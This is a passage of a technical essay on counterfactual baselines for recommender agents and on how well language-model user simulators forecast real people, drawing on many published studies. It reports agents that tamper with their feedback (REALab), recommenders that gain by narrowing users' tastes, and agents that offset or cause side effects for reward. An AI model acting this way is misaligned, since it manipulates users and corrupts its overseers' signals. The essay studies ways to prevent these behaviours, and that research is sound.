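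The penalty's size should also depend on the number of options. In the example with 50 well-predicted feeds and 50 taste-changing ones, the best estimates in the two groups exceed the truth by about 2.2 and 6.7 clicks on average. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate leaves 0.2 and 0.7, which still favours the taste-changing feeds. Subtracting three leaves −0.8 and −2.3, which favours the others. If the simulator forecasts the wrong person with low uncertainty, the penalty is small and does little to correct the error.

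Limiting how far the agent departs from a known policy keeps it near situations the data cover. Language-model training usually does this with a penalty that grows as the agent's choices diverge from those of an earlier model. A cruder limit is to search fewer options. Choosing from 10 feeds instead of 100 lowers the overestimate from $2.5\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma$ on average. Yu and colleagues consider limits on divergence too conservative because such limits penalise all unusual responses alike, including good ones. If a recommender's known policy is last year's algorithm, and that algorithm narrowed people's tastes, staying close to it also preserves that effect.

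Training the simulator separately and then freezing it prevents contamination through retraining, provided its data come from people the agent has not influenced. It does not prevent the agent from exploiting actions the simulator overestimates. The simulated customers in *LOGIGEN* stayed the same throughout training, and the agent still learned habits that worked on only one of them. Phan and colleagues also froze their simulator, but the GPT-5.5 user in the comparison was frozen too, so their result supports making simulators realistic but provides little evidence about the value of keeping them separate.

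A frozen simulator can also become outdated. Suh and colleagues warn that it must remain realistic as the agent's behaviour shifts during training, and one solution they suggest is to retrain it repeatedly. For a counterfactual objective, retraining on the agent's own users would reintroduce contamination. An operator could instead retrain on a randomly chosen group that only ever receives the baseline feed. This would keep the data current and mostly free of the agent's influence, although the agent might still affect people in the group through friends who use the ordinary service.

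## How well models forecast real people under untested conditions

A programmer can look up what an artificial user would have wanted under the baseline, but nobody can do this for a real person. Tests on real people measure several kinds of forecast. In the table, $Y_i(a)$ is what person $i$ would say or do after action $a$, and $\bar a$ is the baseline.

| Forecast | Quantity | How researchers check it |
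|---|---|---|
| A person's answer | $Y_i(a)$ for the action that happened | Ask the person |
| The average effect of a treatment | $E[Y_i(a) - Y_i(\bar a)]$ | Run a randomised experiment |
| How one person would have differed | $Y_i(a) - Y_i(\bar a)$ | No direct check exists |

Average effects and individual differences both involve a baseline that did not happen, as counterfactual objectives do. Most published accuracy figures concern answers.

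### Digital twins and their originals

A digital twin is a language model that receives a long record of one person's answers and then answers new questions as that person would. The best-known early test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, and GPT-4o then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The study's widely cited figure of 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

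In a 2026 revision with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, twins that had both the interview and the person's other survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the ratio is 92%. But a high ratio doesn't require any knowledge of the individual. Assuming that everyone gives the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, a ratio of 75%.

The twins predicted behaviour less well. In five economic games played for real money, their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

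Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on newer material. They already had each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, and they ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. In the table, accuracy is one minus the average distance between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. Correlation measures how well the model's answers distinguish people who give high answers from people who give low ones.

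| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with a language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the long record were no more accurate, within statistical error, than twins given demographic facts. The record somewhat improved how well they ranked people, but the correlation was 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying roughly ten people would estimate the average equally well.

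A stronger language model might not help much. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, the model in the main test. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the same question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29, so the 500 answers probably contain limited information about how people respond to new material.

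Park and colleagues asked about subjects such as religion, family and politics, which often came up in their interviews. Participants had stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions during the interview, and the answer to about another four in ten could be inferred from what they said. A user's tastes after a month on a different feed probably resemble the new material in Peng and colleagues' studies more than these survey questions.

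Both teams looked for leaked answers. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and removed 27 survey questions. Peng and colleagues found signs of a leak from the model's training data. Their twins strongly reproduced people's tendency to keep a default option in a famous experiment, but did not show it in a new one.

Twins also tend to be too similar to each other. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' revision, the standard deviation of the twins' answers was 70% of the human figure when the twins were given demographic information and 87% when they were given interviews and surveys. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents can also exaggerate differences between demographic groups and give some answers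 almost unanimously. An agent that served these simulated people would give too little weight to users with unusual tastes.

In Peng and colleagues' studies, models predicted people more accurately if they had more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Richer information reduced some of these gaps in Park and colleagues' survey. The difference between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic information to 2.7 with interviews and surveys. People's own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so the remaining gap may not reflect a fault in the models. However, the gap between religious-attendance groups grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

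These tests of individual answers did not cover what the same person would have said under another condition. That is difficult to determine because, in the retest, people changed about a fifth of their survey answers in two weeks without any experimental treatment between the surveys. A user's answer can therefore differ from an excellent forecast of the baseline answer even if the recommender had no influence.

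### Forecasts that run on their own output

To forecast a month of a person's choices under the baseline, a user model has to base each prediction on its own earlier predictions, as Carroll and colleagues' program did with artificial users. A test that gives the model the person's real earlier choices at every step measures an easier skill.

This difference matters for Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the published study, tested it on participants whose data were held out of training. Its average negative log-likelihood, a measure of prediction error, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur therefore typically gave a person's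 actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It also predicted choices well in several modified and unfamiliar tasks.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur run on its own choices. In one task, a player chooses between two options that pay out 80% and 20% of the time, and the probabilities swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted individual choices better than the original Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people.

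A model can predict a player's next choice well but simulate the player badly. Suppose a player chooses the first option for 50 rounds and the second for another 50, and a model always repeats the previous choice. If it copies the player's actual previous choice, it makes only one mistake after the first round. If it starts with the first option and copies its own previous choice, it never switches, so it is wrong in all of the last 50 rounds.

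The other two tests used human data. In a task from Centaur's training set, 31 people had either one or six free choices between two options, and explored more when they had more choices left. Centaur predicted their next choices about as well as a task-specific model, but did not reproduce this pattern when making choices on its own. The third task, a card-sorting test, was not in its training data. Centaur did worse than a task-specific model at both predicting and generating choices, and it kept following old rules for longer than people did.

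Centaur has succeeded in at least one free-running test, a two-step decision task described in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026). The mix of strategies among its simulated players resembled the mix among people. But a simulator's success on one task is weak evidence about its performance on another, even when both tasks are in its training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which favours using such simulators in research, recommends continually calibrating them against human data they were not trained on.

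*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the mental processes behind it. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. That is reasonable where forecasts can be checked against human data. Under an untested baseline, a designer also needs some reason beyond good prediction under old conditions to think that the regularities in the data will continue to hold. Centaur's training also did not solve the problem of individual differences. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT models.

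### Predicting the average effect of a treatment

Randomised experiments give researchers a true average effect to compare with a forecast. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 as a simulated participant in 154 published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions are closer to the counterfactual task because they can show which kinds of people respond differently.

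Since those experiments were already published, the model might have remembered their results. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 70 US survey experiments involving 119,330 people and 469 effects. GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt and Ashokkumar, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. In a second archive of 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower but comparable to expert forecasters'.

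This is good evidence that models can rank treatments they have not seen. But a high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size. Forecasts of 5, 10 and 15 would correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4 consistently overestimated effects. In five experiments with Park and colleagues' participants, effects among the twins given the most information had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large. In one of the five, people showed a negligible effect of 0.04 standard deviations, while twins with only demographic information showed 0.23 and twins with survey answers showed −0.16.

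A model can also get better at predicting answers while getting worse at predicting effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three small language models with 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 points for two regressions trained on human data. Their predictions of average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4.

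When Li and Ji showed the models examples of similar people's answers, individual predictions improved, but errors in the average effect grew in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's forecasts of climate-friendly actions, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason from a psychological theory reduced the overall error in effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 but did not reliably improve individual predictions. Newer models may do better, but an operator who selects a user model by how well it predicts logged choices could still choose one that estimates effects poorly.

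An estimated effect is the difference between two forecasts, so errors that are the same under both conditions cancel. If a model puts average support ten points too low both with and without a treatment, it still gets the effect right. If it is two points too high with the treatment and two too low without, each forecast is more accurate, but the estimated effect is off by four points. Many counterfactual objectives don't benefit from this cancellation because they use the simulated person's preferences directly, rather than a difference between two simulations.

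The most accurate forecasts of a baseline come from research on job training. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used tax records for all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what trainees would have earned without training. They used these predictions to estimate the effects of training, then compared their estimates with the results of 37 randomised trials. The typical error was about as large as the trials' own, and 60% smaller than that of the statistical methods used in earlier work.

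This result shows that a learned model can forecast how people's lives would have gone otherwise, at least on average. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Most adults never joined a given programme, so the records included many similar people who lived without it. For a service that almost everyone uses, there are few such people to learn from, and no national record of their tastes is available.

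### Experiments that ran a baseline

Researchers have also put real people in a baseline condition. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation lowered a measure of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations and news knowledge by 0.19, and raised self-reported well-being by 0.09.

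In a larger experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott and colleagues (2024) studied about 35,000 users, some of whom deactivated one of the two services for six weeks. The effects on polarisation were close to zero. A polarisation forecast based on the 2018 result would have been wrong two years later, even for the same kind of baseline on the same service.

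Other experiments changed the feed without removing the service. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the services and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but showed no detectable change in polarisation or political knowledge. The experiment measured political attitudes, so it does not show whether users' tastes in posts changed.

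On X, the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed users started with. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some political opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. People who are moved to a baseline feed therefore cannot stand in for people who have always used it.

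### Persuasion and the precision a forecast needs

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let 3,160 people use a chatbot for a four-week baseline period, then randomly assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

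The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point of support for a $1,500 monthly payment. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Strong effects from open persuasion are not unusual. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

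The covert effect was small partly because 40% of that group never encountered the topic. Even among those who received a covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it. In an earlier test on the same platform, a conversation about social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

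An operator could try to detect these effects by comparing users with a forecast of the baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the standard error of the comparison can be at most the effect divided by 2.8. The table gives this limit for each effect and estimates how many people a similar randomised trial would need, by scaling Velez and colleagues' standard errors.

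| | Covert persuasion | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion index | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Largest usable standard error | 0.012 SD | 0.13 SD |
| People needed in a trial | about 5,600 | about 60 |
| Effect on support for the payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| Largest usable standard error | 0.36 points | 7.5 points |
| People needed in a trial | about 37,000 | about 110 |

Even the real trial was too small to detect the 1-point shift (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points), although the more precise index did show a small effect. A simulation can include any number of people, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If the model's prediction for the average person is wrong, adding more simulated people will not correct it.

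Existing models are far less precise than covert persuasion requires. Peng and colleagues' twins missed human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, and Park and colleagues' best-informed twins missed them by 0.16. These errors were measured on other questions, but they are roughly ten times and five times the covert effect. An operator who used people's real opinions, as though the covert arguments had never happened, would misjudge the average by only 0.034 standard deviations. Simulation is more accurate than using real opinions only when the influence is larger than the model's error. Based on these figures, twins like Park and colleagues' would meet that condition for the open conversation, where they would be closer to the baseline average than people's real opinions are.

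Another reason to simulate opinions, besides accuracy, is that using real ones would restore the agent's incentive to change them. But with errors this large, a user model's predictions could be much further from a person's uninfluenced opinions than the slightly influenced opinions they replace. Effects on individuals may also be larger than the average. A net shift of 1 point could mean that one person in a hundred changed sides, or that eleven moved towards the chatbot's position and ten moved away from it.

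Another randomised group would forecast the baseline much better. In Velez and colleagues' study, two groups used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. Before the open conversation, their average opinions differed by 0.009 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.024.

### Keeping some users on the baseline

An operator can exploit this by keeping a random group of users on the baseline and correcting the user model's forecasts with their real answers. Let $f_i$ be the forecast for each of $N$ users, and let $B$ be a random group of $n$ users who receive the baseline. The corrected estimate of the population average is

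$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in B}(Y_j - f_j).$$

The second term measures the forecasts' average error and removes it. If a model predicts 60% average support for a policy and overestimates by 8 points in the baseline group, the corrected figure is 52%. The correction works even with a poor model, as long as the model has not learned from the answers the operator uses to check it.

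A better model makes the estimate more precise. If its forecasts have correlation $r$ with people's answers and are correctly scaled, they remove a fraction $r^2$ of the variance that comes from sampling the baseline group. At the correlation of 0.2 found for Peng and colleagues' twins, the reduction is 4%, so the estimate still relies almost entirely on the group's own answers. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction would be 81%.

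*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses model predictions in a similar way and warns that leaked outcomes could bias the result. As one check, the researchers asked the model where to submit papers that had appeared in *Science*. It never suggested *Science* when the question was open-ended, which is some evidence that it had not memorised those papers.

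With a baseline group of 10,000 people, the operator can estimate a population average with a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations. A minority that makes up 1% of users has only about 100 people in that group, so the standard error for its average rises to 0.1. The operator can correct the forecast for each recorded subgroup, but small subgroups need either a larger baseline group or oversampling.

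Like any trial, such a group cannot show what a particular user outside it would have wanted. After the correction, the user model may predict the right share of people with narrow tastes but assign those tastes to the wrong people. A recommender that serves each user separately would then make many mistakes that do not show up in the population average.

Influence between users also makes a recommender's effect hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender raises the share of people with narrow tastes by 4 points through their own feeds and by 3 points through what their friends pass on. If 1% of users receive the baseline feed, their friends still use the ordinary one. Comparing the two groups then shows an effect of about 4 points, but switching everyone to the baseline would lower the share by 7. Allcott and colleagues' deactivation experiments have the same limitation,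 since most of the participants' friends stayed on the services. Assigning whole communities to the baseline can capture more of this influence, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare and does not stop influence between communities. It also does not undo the service's effect on what people write. If authors write posts to suit the ordinary ranking algorithm, users with a chronological feed will read those posts too.

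The length of a trial also limits what researchers can learn from the group. They cannot infer the effects of five years on a baseline from eight weeks, because effects may fade, accumulate or outlast the feed that caused them. A longer trial gives participants more time to leave, and if people leave one feed more often than the other, those who remain are no longer comparable. Even in Velez and colleagues' trial, only 2,566 of the 3,160 participants completed the final survey. An operator could assign new users to the baseline from their first day and follow them for years, but it would need a model to forecast the fifth year until those five years had passed.

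## Null-action, random, prior-policy and frozen-state baselines compared

An operator who sets aside a random group of users for the baseline still has to decide what to show them. The operator could show them no posts, posts picked at random, or the posts that last year's algorithm would have picked. Each option produces a different counterfactual human, and the easiest to study tend to be those the service has changed most.

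An invented example puts numbers on this trade-off. A user's preference lies between 0, for calm posts, and 1, for outrage. It starts at 0.30 and at each step moves a tenth of the way towards the content shown. If the content has the constant value $c$, the preference after $n$ steps is

$$x_n = c + (0.30 - c)\times 0.9^n.$$

Under the null-action baseline, the user sees no content and their preference doesn't change. The random baseline shows content that averages 0.5, and the prior policy, last year's algorithm, shows content at 0.9. The operator's user model has the right formula but uses a rate of 0.12 instead of the correct 0.10.

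| Baseline | True preference after ten steps | Forecast | Forecast error | Baseline gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No content | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Random content | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Prior policy | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

In the two rows with content, the baseline gap is about nine times the forecast error, so a perfect model would remove only a tenth of the difference between the simulated user and the uninfluenced one. This kind of forecast error is also near its largest at ten steps, because the preference settles at the average of the content at either rate. After 50 steps, both errors are below 0.01, while the gaps have grown to about 0.20 and 0.60.

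The zero error in the first row depends on the assumption that nothing except posts moves the preference. Suppose that without the service, friends and television pull the user a tenth of the way towards 0.40 at each step. The true preference is then 0.37, but a model that accounts only for posts still forecasts 0.30. That error of 0.07 is larger than either of the others, and an operator with no data on people without the service could not detect it.

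### Doing nothing

Researchers who study side effects, the disruptions an agent causes while pursuing its task, also compare agents with a baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define inaction as repeating a "noop", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. They contrast this with Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's definition, under which nobody ever turns the agent on. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that the two definitions can differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

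For a service people rely on, "no content" can mean several different situations. If the user in the example never joined, their preference is 0.30. If the service goes blank after ten steps of the prior policy, their preference stays at 0.69. If a new user finds a blank page and spends the ten steps on a rival service that shows content at 0.7, their preference reaches 0.56. The Facebook deactivation experiments of Allcott and colleagues measured another situation, a break of a few weeks by established users whose friends mostly stayed.

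Inaction can also be disastrous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. Starting the baseline earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, the noop on a winding road always leads to a crash, which would spill the coffee anyway, so a penalty for side effects does not apply when the agent spills coffee in the car.

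A path-specific objective has a similar problem, because it computes the reward for whatever person the baseline produces. Suppose people rely on an assistant to remind them to take their medicine. If doing nothing means that the assistant stops sending reminders tomorrow, the counterfactual human wrongly believes that no dose is due, and the agent chooses its actions to suit someone with that belief. If it means that the assistant never existed, the same person probably uses a pill box and knows when a dose is due. The designer has to specify which of these "doing nothing" means.

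Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. For a recommender, the equivalent might be a chronological feed. That would keep the service working, but it would also influence people, so the operator would accept some baseline gap in return for a baseline they can observe.

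Although the agent cannot affect how the user's life would have gone without it, it can affect the operator's estimate of that life if the estimate relies on a faulty model of how the user reacts to the agent's posts.

### Random content

Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is a user who has access to all content, can process it, and fully controls how their own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they approximate the baseline with random content, which at least removes the recommender's control over what people see. Random content still influences users, and in their experiment it moved most of the artificial users well away from their starting preferences.

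The size of this influence depends on the catalogue the program samples from. The example's random content averages 0.5 only because the available posts do. If they averaged 0.7, the user's preference after ten steps would be 0.56 instead of 0.43, doubling the baseline gap.

The agent can also affect the baseline through the catalogue. If authors learn from its recommendations that outrage attracts more readers, they will write more of it, and later random samples will contain more of it. This violates Farquhar and colleagues' condition that the simulated value must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. An operator could restore the condition by sampling from a catalogue fixed before the agent started, but the simulated user would then read only old posts.

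Many services already insert some random posts into ordinary feeds, but data from those feeds don't show what happens when every post is random. If each slot independently has a 5% chance of being filled at random, the chance that a user receives ten random posts in a row is about one in ten trillion. To observe the baseline, the operator has to give some users random content for the whole period.

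Even then, users' preferences would differ by chance. If the content is spread evenly between 0 and 1, preferences after ten steps average 0.43, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A perfect model can predict this distribution but not where a particular user would have ended up in it, because no random feed was ever drawn for them.

### An earlier policy

The prior policy is the best documented baseline. Everyone who used the service last year received it, so the operator can read its outcome of 0.69 from records of similar users and see that the model's forecast of 0.73 is too high. However, the records go out of date because they describe people responding to last year's news. Keeping a random group on the old algorithm would fix this but would leave the baseline gap at 0.39.

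Operators often replace their algorithms, and they might compare each new version with the one before it. Suppose the original policy shows content at 0.30, which leaves the user's preference unchanged, and people click most on posts slightly more extreme than their taste. In each ten-step round, the operator starts from the user's current preference and forecasts the preference that the previous policy would have produced. The new policy then shows content 0.10 above that forecast.

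| Round | Baseline preference at the end of the round | Content shown | Real preference at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Every forecast in this table is exact, and no policy gains by changing the baseline within its own round. The preference still rises from 0.30 to 0.70, because each round's baseline includes the previous round's influence as part of the user's normal development. The baseline gap grows from zero to 0.34. If the agent's score were also summed over several rounds, the agent would have a reason to speed up this drift, since its actions in one round determine the baseline in the next.

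Keeping the original policy as a permanent baseline limits the damage. If the operator always forecasts from the user's original preference, the content stays at 0.40 and the user's real preference never exceeds it. If the operator forecasts from the user's current preference, still using the original policy, the real preference levels off at about 0.45.

### Frozen preferences and hand-written rules

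Freezing the preference avoids forecasting. The operator records the user's preference once and uses that value in every later calculation. In the example this gives 0.30, the same as showing no content, because only posts move the preference. If life outside the service would have moved it to 0.37, the frozen value is 0.07 too low. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline because people's preferences routinely change even without a recommender.

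The method's weakness depends on when the operator takes the measurement. The agent cannot affect a value recorded before it started work, but that value becomes outdated. A value recorded today is current, but it reflects the effects of everything the agent has done so far.

In the ice-cream task of Farquhar and colleagues, pushing a person into a river opens a short path and raises the available reward from 1 to 10. The baseline is the person's present position. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path. It averaged a reward of 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that made no mistakes. Under a corrected score that subtracted 11 for pushing, it averaged 0.9, while an ordinary agent that always pushed got −1. If the designer had instead frozen the baseline at the person's starting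 position, the agent would have treated the short path as blocked even after an accident had cleared it.

Random actions would be a poor baseline for this task. One of the agent's three actions is pushing, so one random action puts the baseline person in the river a third of the time. The agent could first try the blocked path without penalty and expect at least 3.3 from the next step, compared with 1 from the long path. But the real person hasn't moved, so the agent would make the same calculation at every step and never reach the ice cream.

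A frozen state can also preserve a change that the agent caused. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until a system shows him some, after which he wants more. If the designer freezes Bob's preferences before this change, the agent leaves him alone, but if the designer freezes them afterwards, the agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories and revives his interest if he loses it by chance. Periodically remeasuring his preferences may not help, because while he is influenced, Bob says he wants to stay as he is.

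A designer can write a rule for how the preference would change instead of freezing it. Farquhar and colleagues call this a state baseline and consider it reasonable when the designer knows how the delicate state tends to develop. For example, if preferences move 2% of the way towards 0.5 at each step, the preference is 0.34 after ten steps. The agent cannot affect the rule unless the designer adjusts it to fit recent users.

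Whether the difference between 0.34 and 0.30 is forecast error or baseline gap depends on what the designer meant the rule to do. If the rule estimates life without the service, the difference is forecast error, and the designer could correct it with data on people without the service. If the rule defines the comparison, the forecast is correct by definition and all 0.04 is baseline gap. Frozen preferences have the same ambiguity.

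### Sampling again from the current policy

A designer can also use the agent's current policy as the baseline. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn from a supervisor's approval but can corrupt it. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the queried action. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline in which the baseline policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time.

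Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount by which the action actually taken inflates the reported figure. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters, the average update is proportional to

$$E[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

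The last factor is zero because raising the probability of some actions lowers the probability of others by the same total, so the inflation has no effect on average. Separating the expression into two terms requires $c$ to be independent of the query, which means an action must inflate the approval of every query equally.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, where agents can push the blocks that store their feedback. An agent trained on ordinary rewards tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average return of 1.0. An agent that learned from approval of the action it had just taken tampered in 18% and had an average return of 13.4. Separate queries reduced tampering to 6% and raised the return to 13.7. An agent whose rewards could not be corrupted also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the remaining cases were probably accidents. Most of the improvement came from switching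 to approval, which the agent maximises one step at a time. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so it was more reliable than a person would be.

The method's main assumption fails when users' tastes change. In the two-feed example, the outrage feed raises its own value by narrowing users' tastes. Suppose the current policy shows the outrage feed to a fraction $p$ of users, and the operator asks each user to rate a separately drawn feed. The average approval is then $30 + 30p$ for the outrage feed and $40 - 20p$ for the varied one. If $p$ starts at 0.1, training moves everyone to the varied feed. If it starts at 0.3, training moves everyone to the outrage feed, even though no single recommendation is rewarded for the tastes it creates.

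Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings and fails when an action raises approval specifically for itself. They hope the method may still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, and in the example it does work up to $p = 0.2$. Farquhar and colleagues add that this baseline depends on the current policy by design, while the standard proofs that learning settles on a good policy require one that does not.

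### Restarting the baseline or running it from the beginning

Every baseline that involves a forecast needs a starting point. It can run from the day the user joined, or it can restart from the user's present state at each decision. Krakovna and colleagues compared these options for agents that pay a penalty for departing from the baseline:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the departure from it and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

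In one small test world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop it being eaten under two of the three measures of deviation from the baseline. Using inaction as the baseline removed this interference, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline caused a different problem. In another world, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. Because the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. A "stepwise" baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done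 nothing instead of its latest action, prevented both offsetting and interference. All these agents used a perfect model of inaction, so the experiments isolate the effect of the baseline from forecast error.

A path-specific agent has no reason to offset changes to the delicate state, because its score uses the baseline value whatever the real one is. Running the baseline from the beginning is therefore less of a drawback for such an agent than for one that receives a penalty. Restarting the baseline at each step is a serious drawback, because the agent then serves a preference that it created itself. Suppose the agent shows content at 0.9 for ten steps, and the baseline action is to show nothing. A baseline that runs from the beginning stays at 0.30, while a stepwise baseline follows the real user one step behind and reaches 0.67 by the tenth step.

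Restarting makes forecasts more accurate. With the wrong rate of 0.12, the ten-step forecast under random content is off by 0.014, while a one-step forecast from 0.67 is off by only 0.003. Restarting also accounts for outside changes, such as a friend's enthusiasm for chess, without a model of the friend.

Delayed effects are harder to handle with a restarting baseline. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues propose predicting the later consequences of each action and penalising them immediately, so the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the next baseline includes the broken vase, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. The same problem arises when a recommender persuades a user to follow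 an inflammatory account. From the next step onwards, the restarted forecast includes everything that account posts as part of the user's ordinary life.

The context-swapping method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) moves recommenders between populations of users and never restarts its comparison. It worked in two very simple tests but not in the paper's recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to the populations growing apart over time. A population with a different history is a poor guide to how the present users would have developed.

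### The parent gridworld with other baselines

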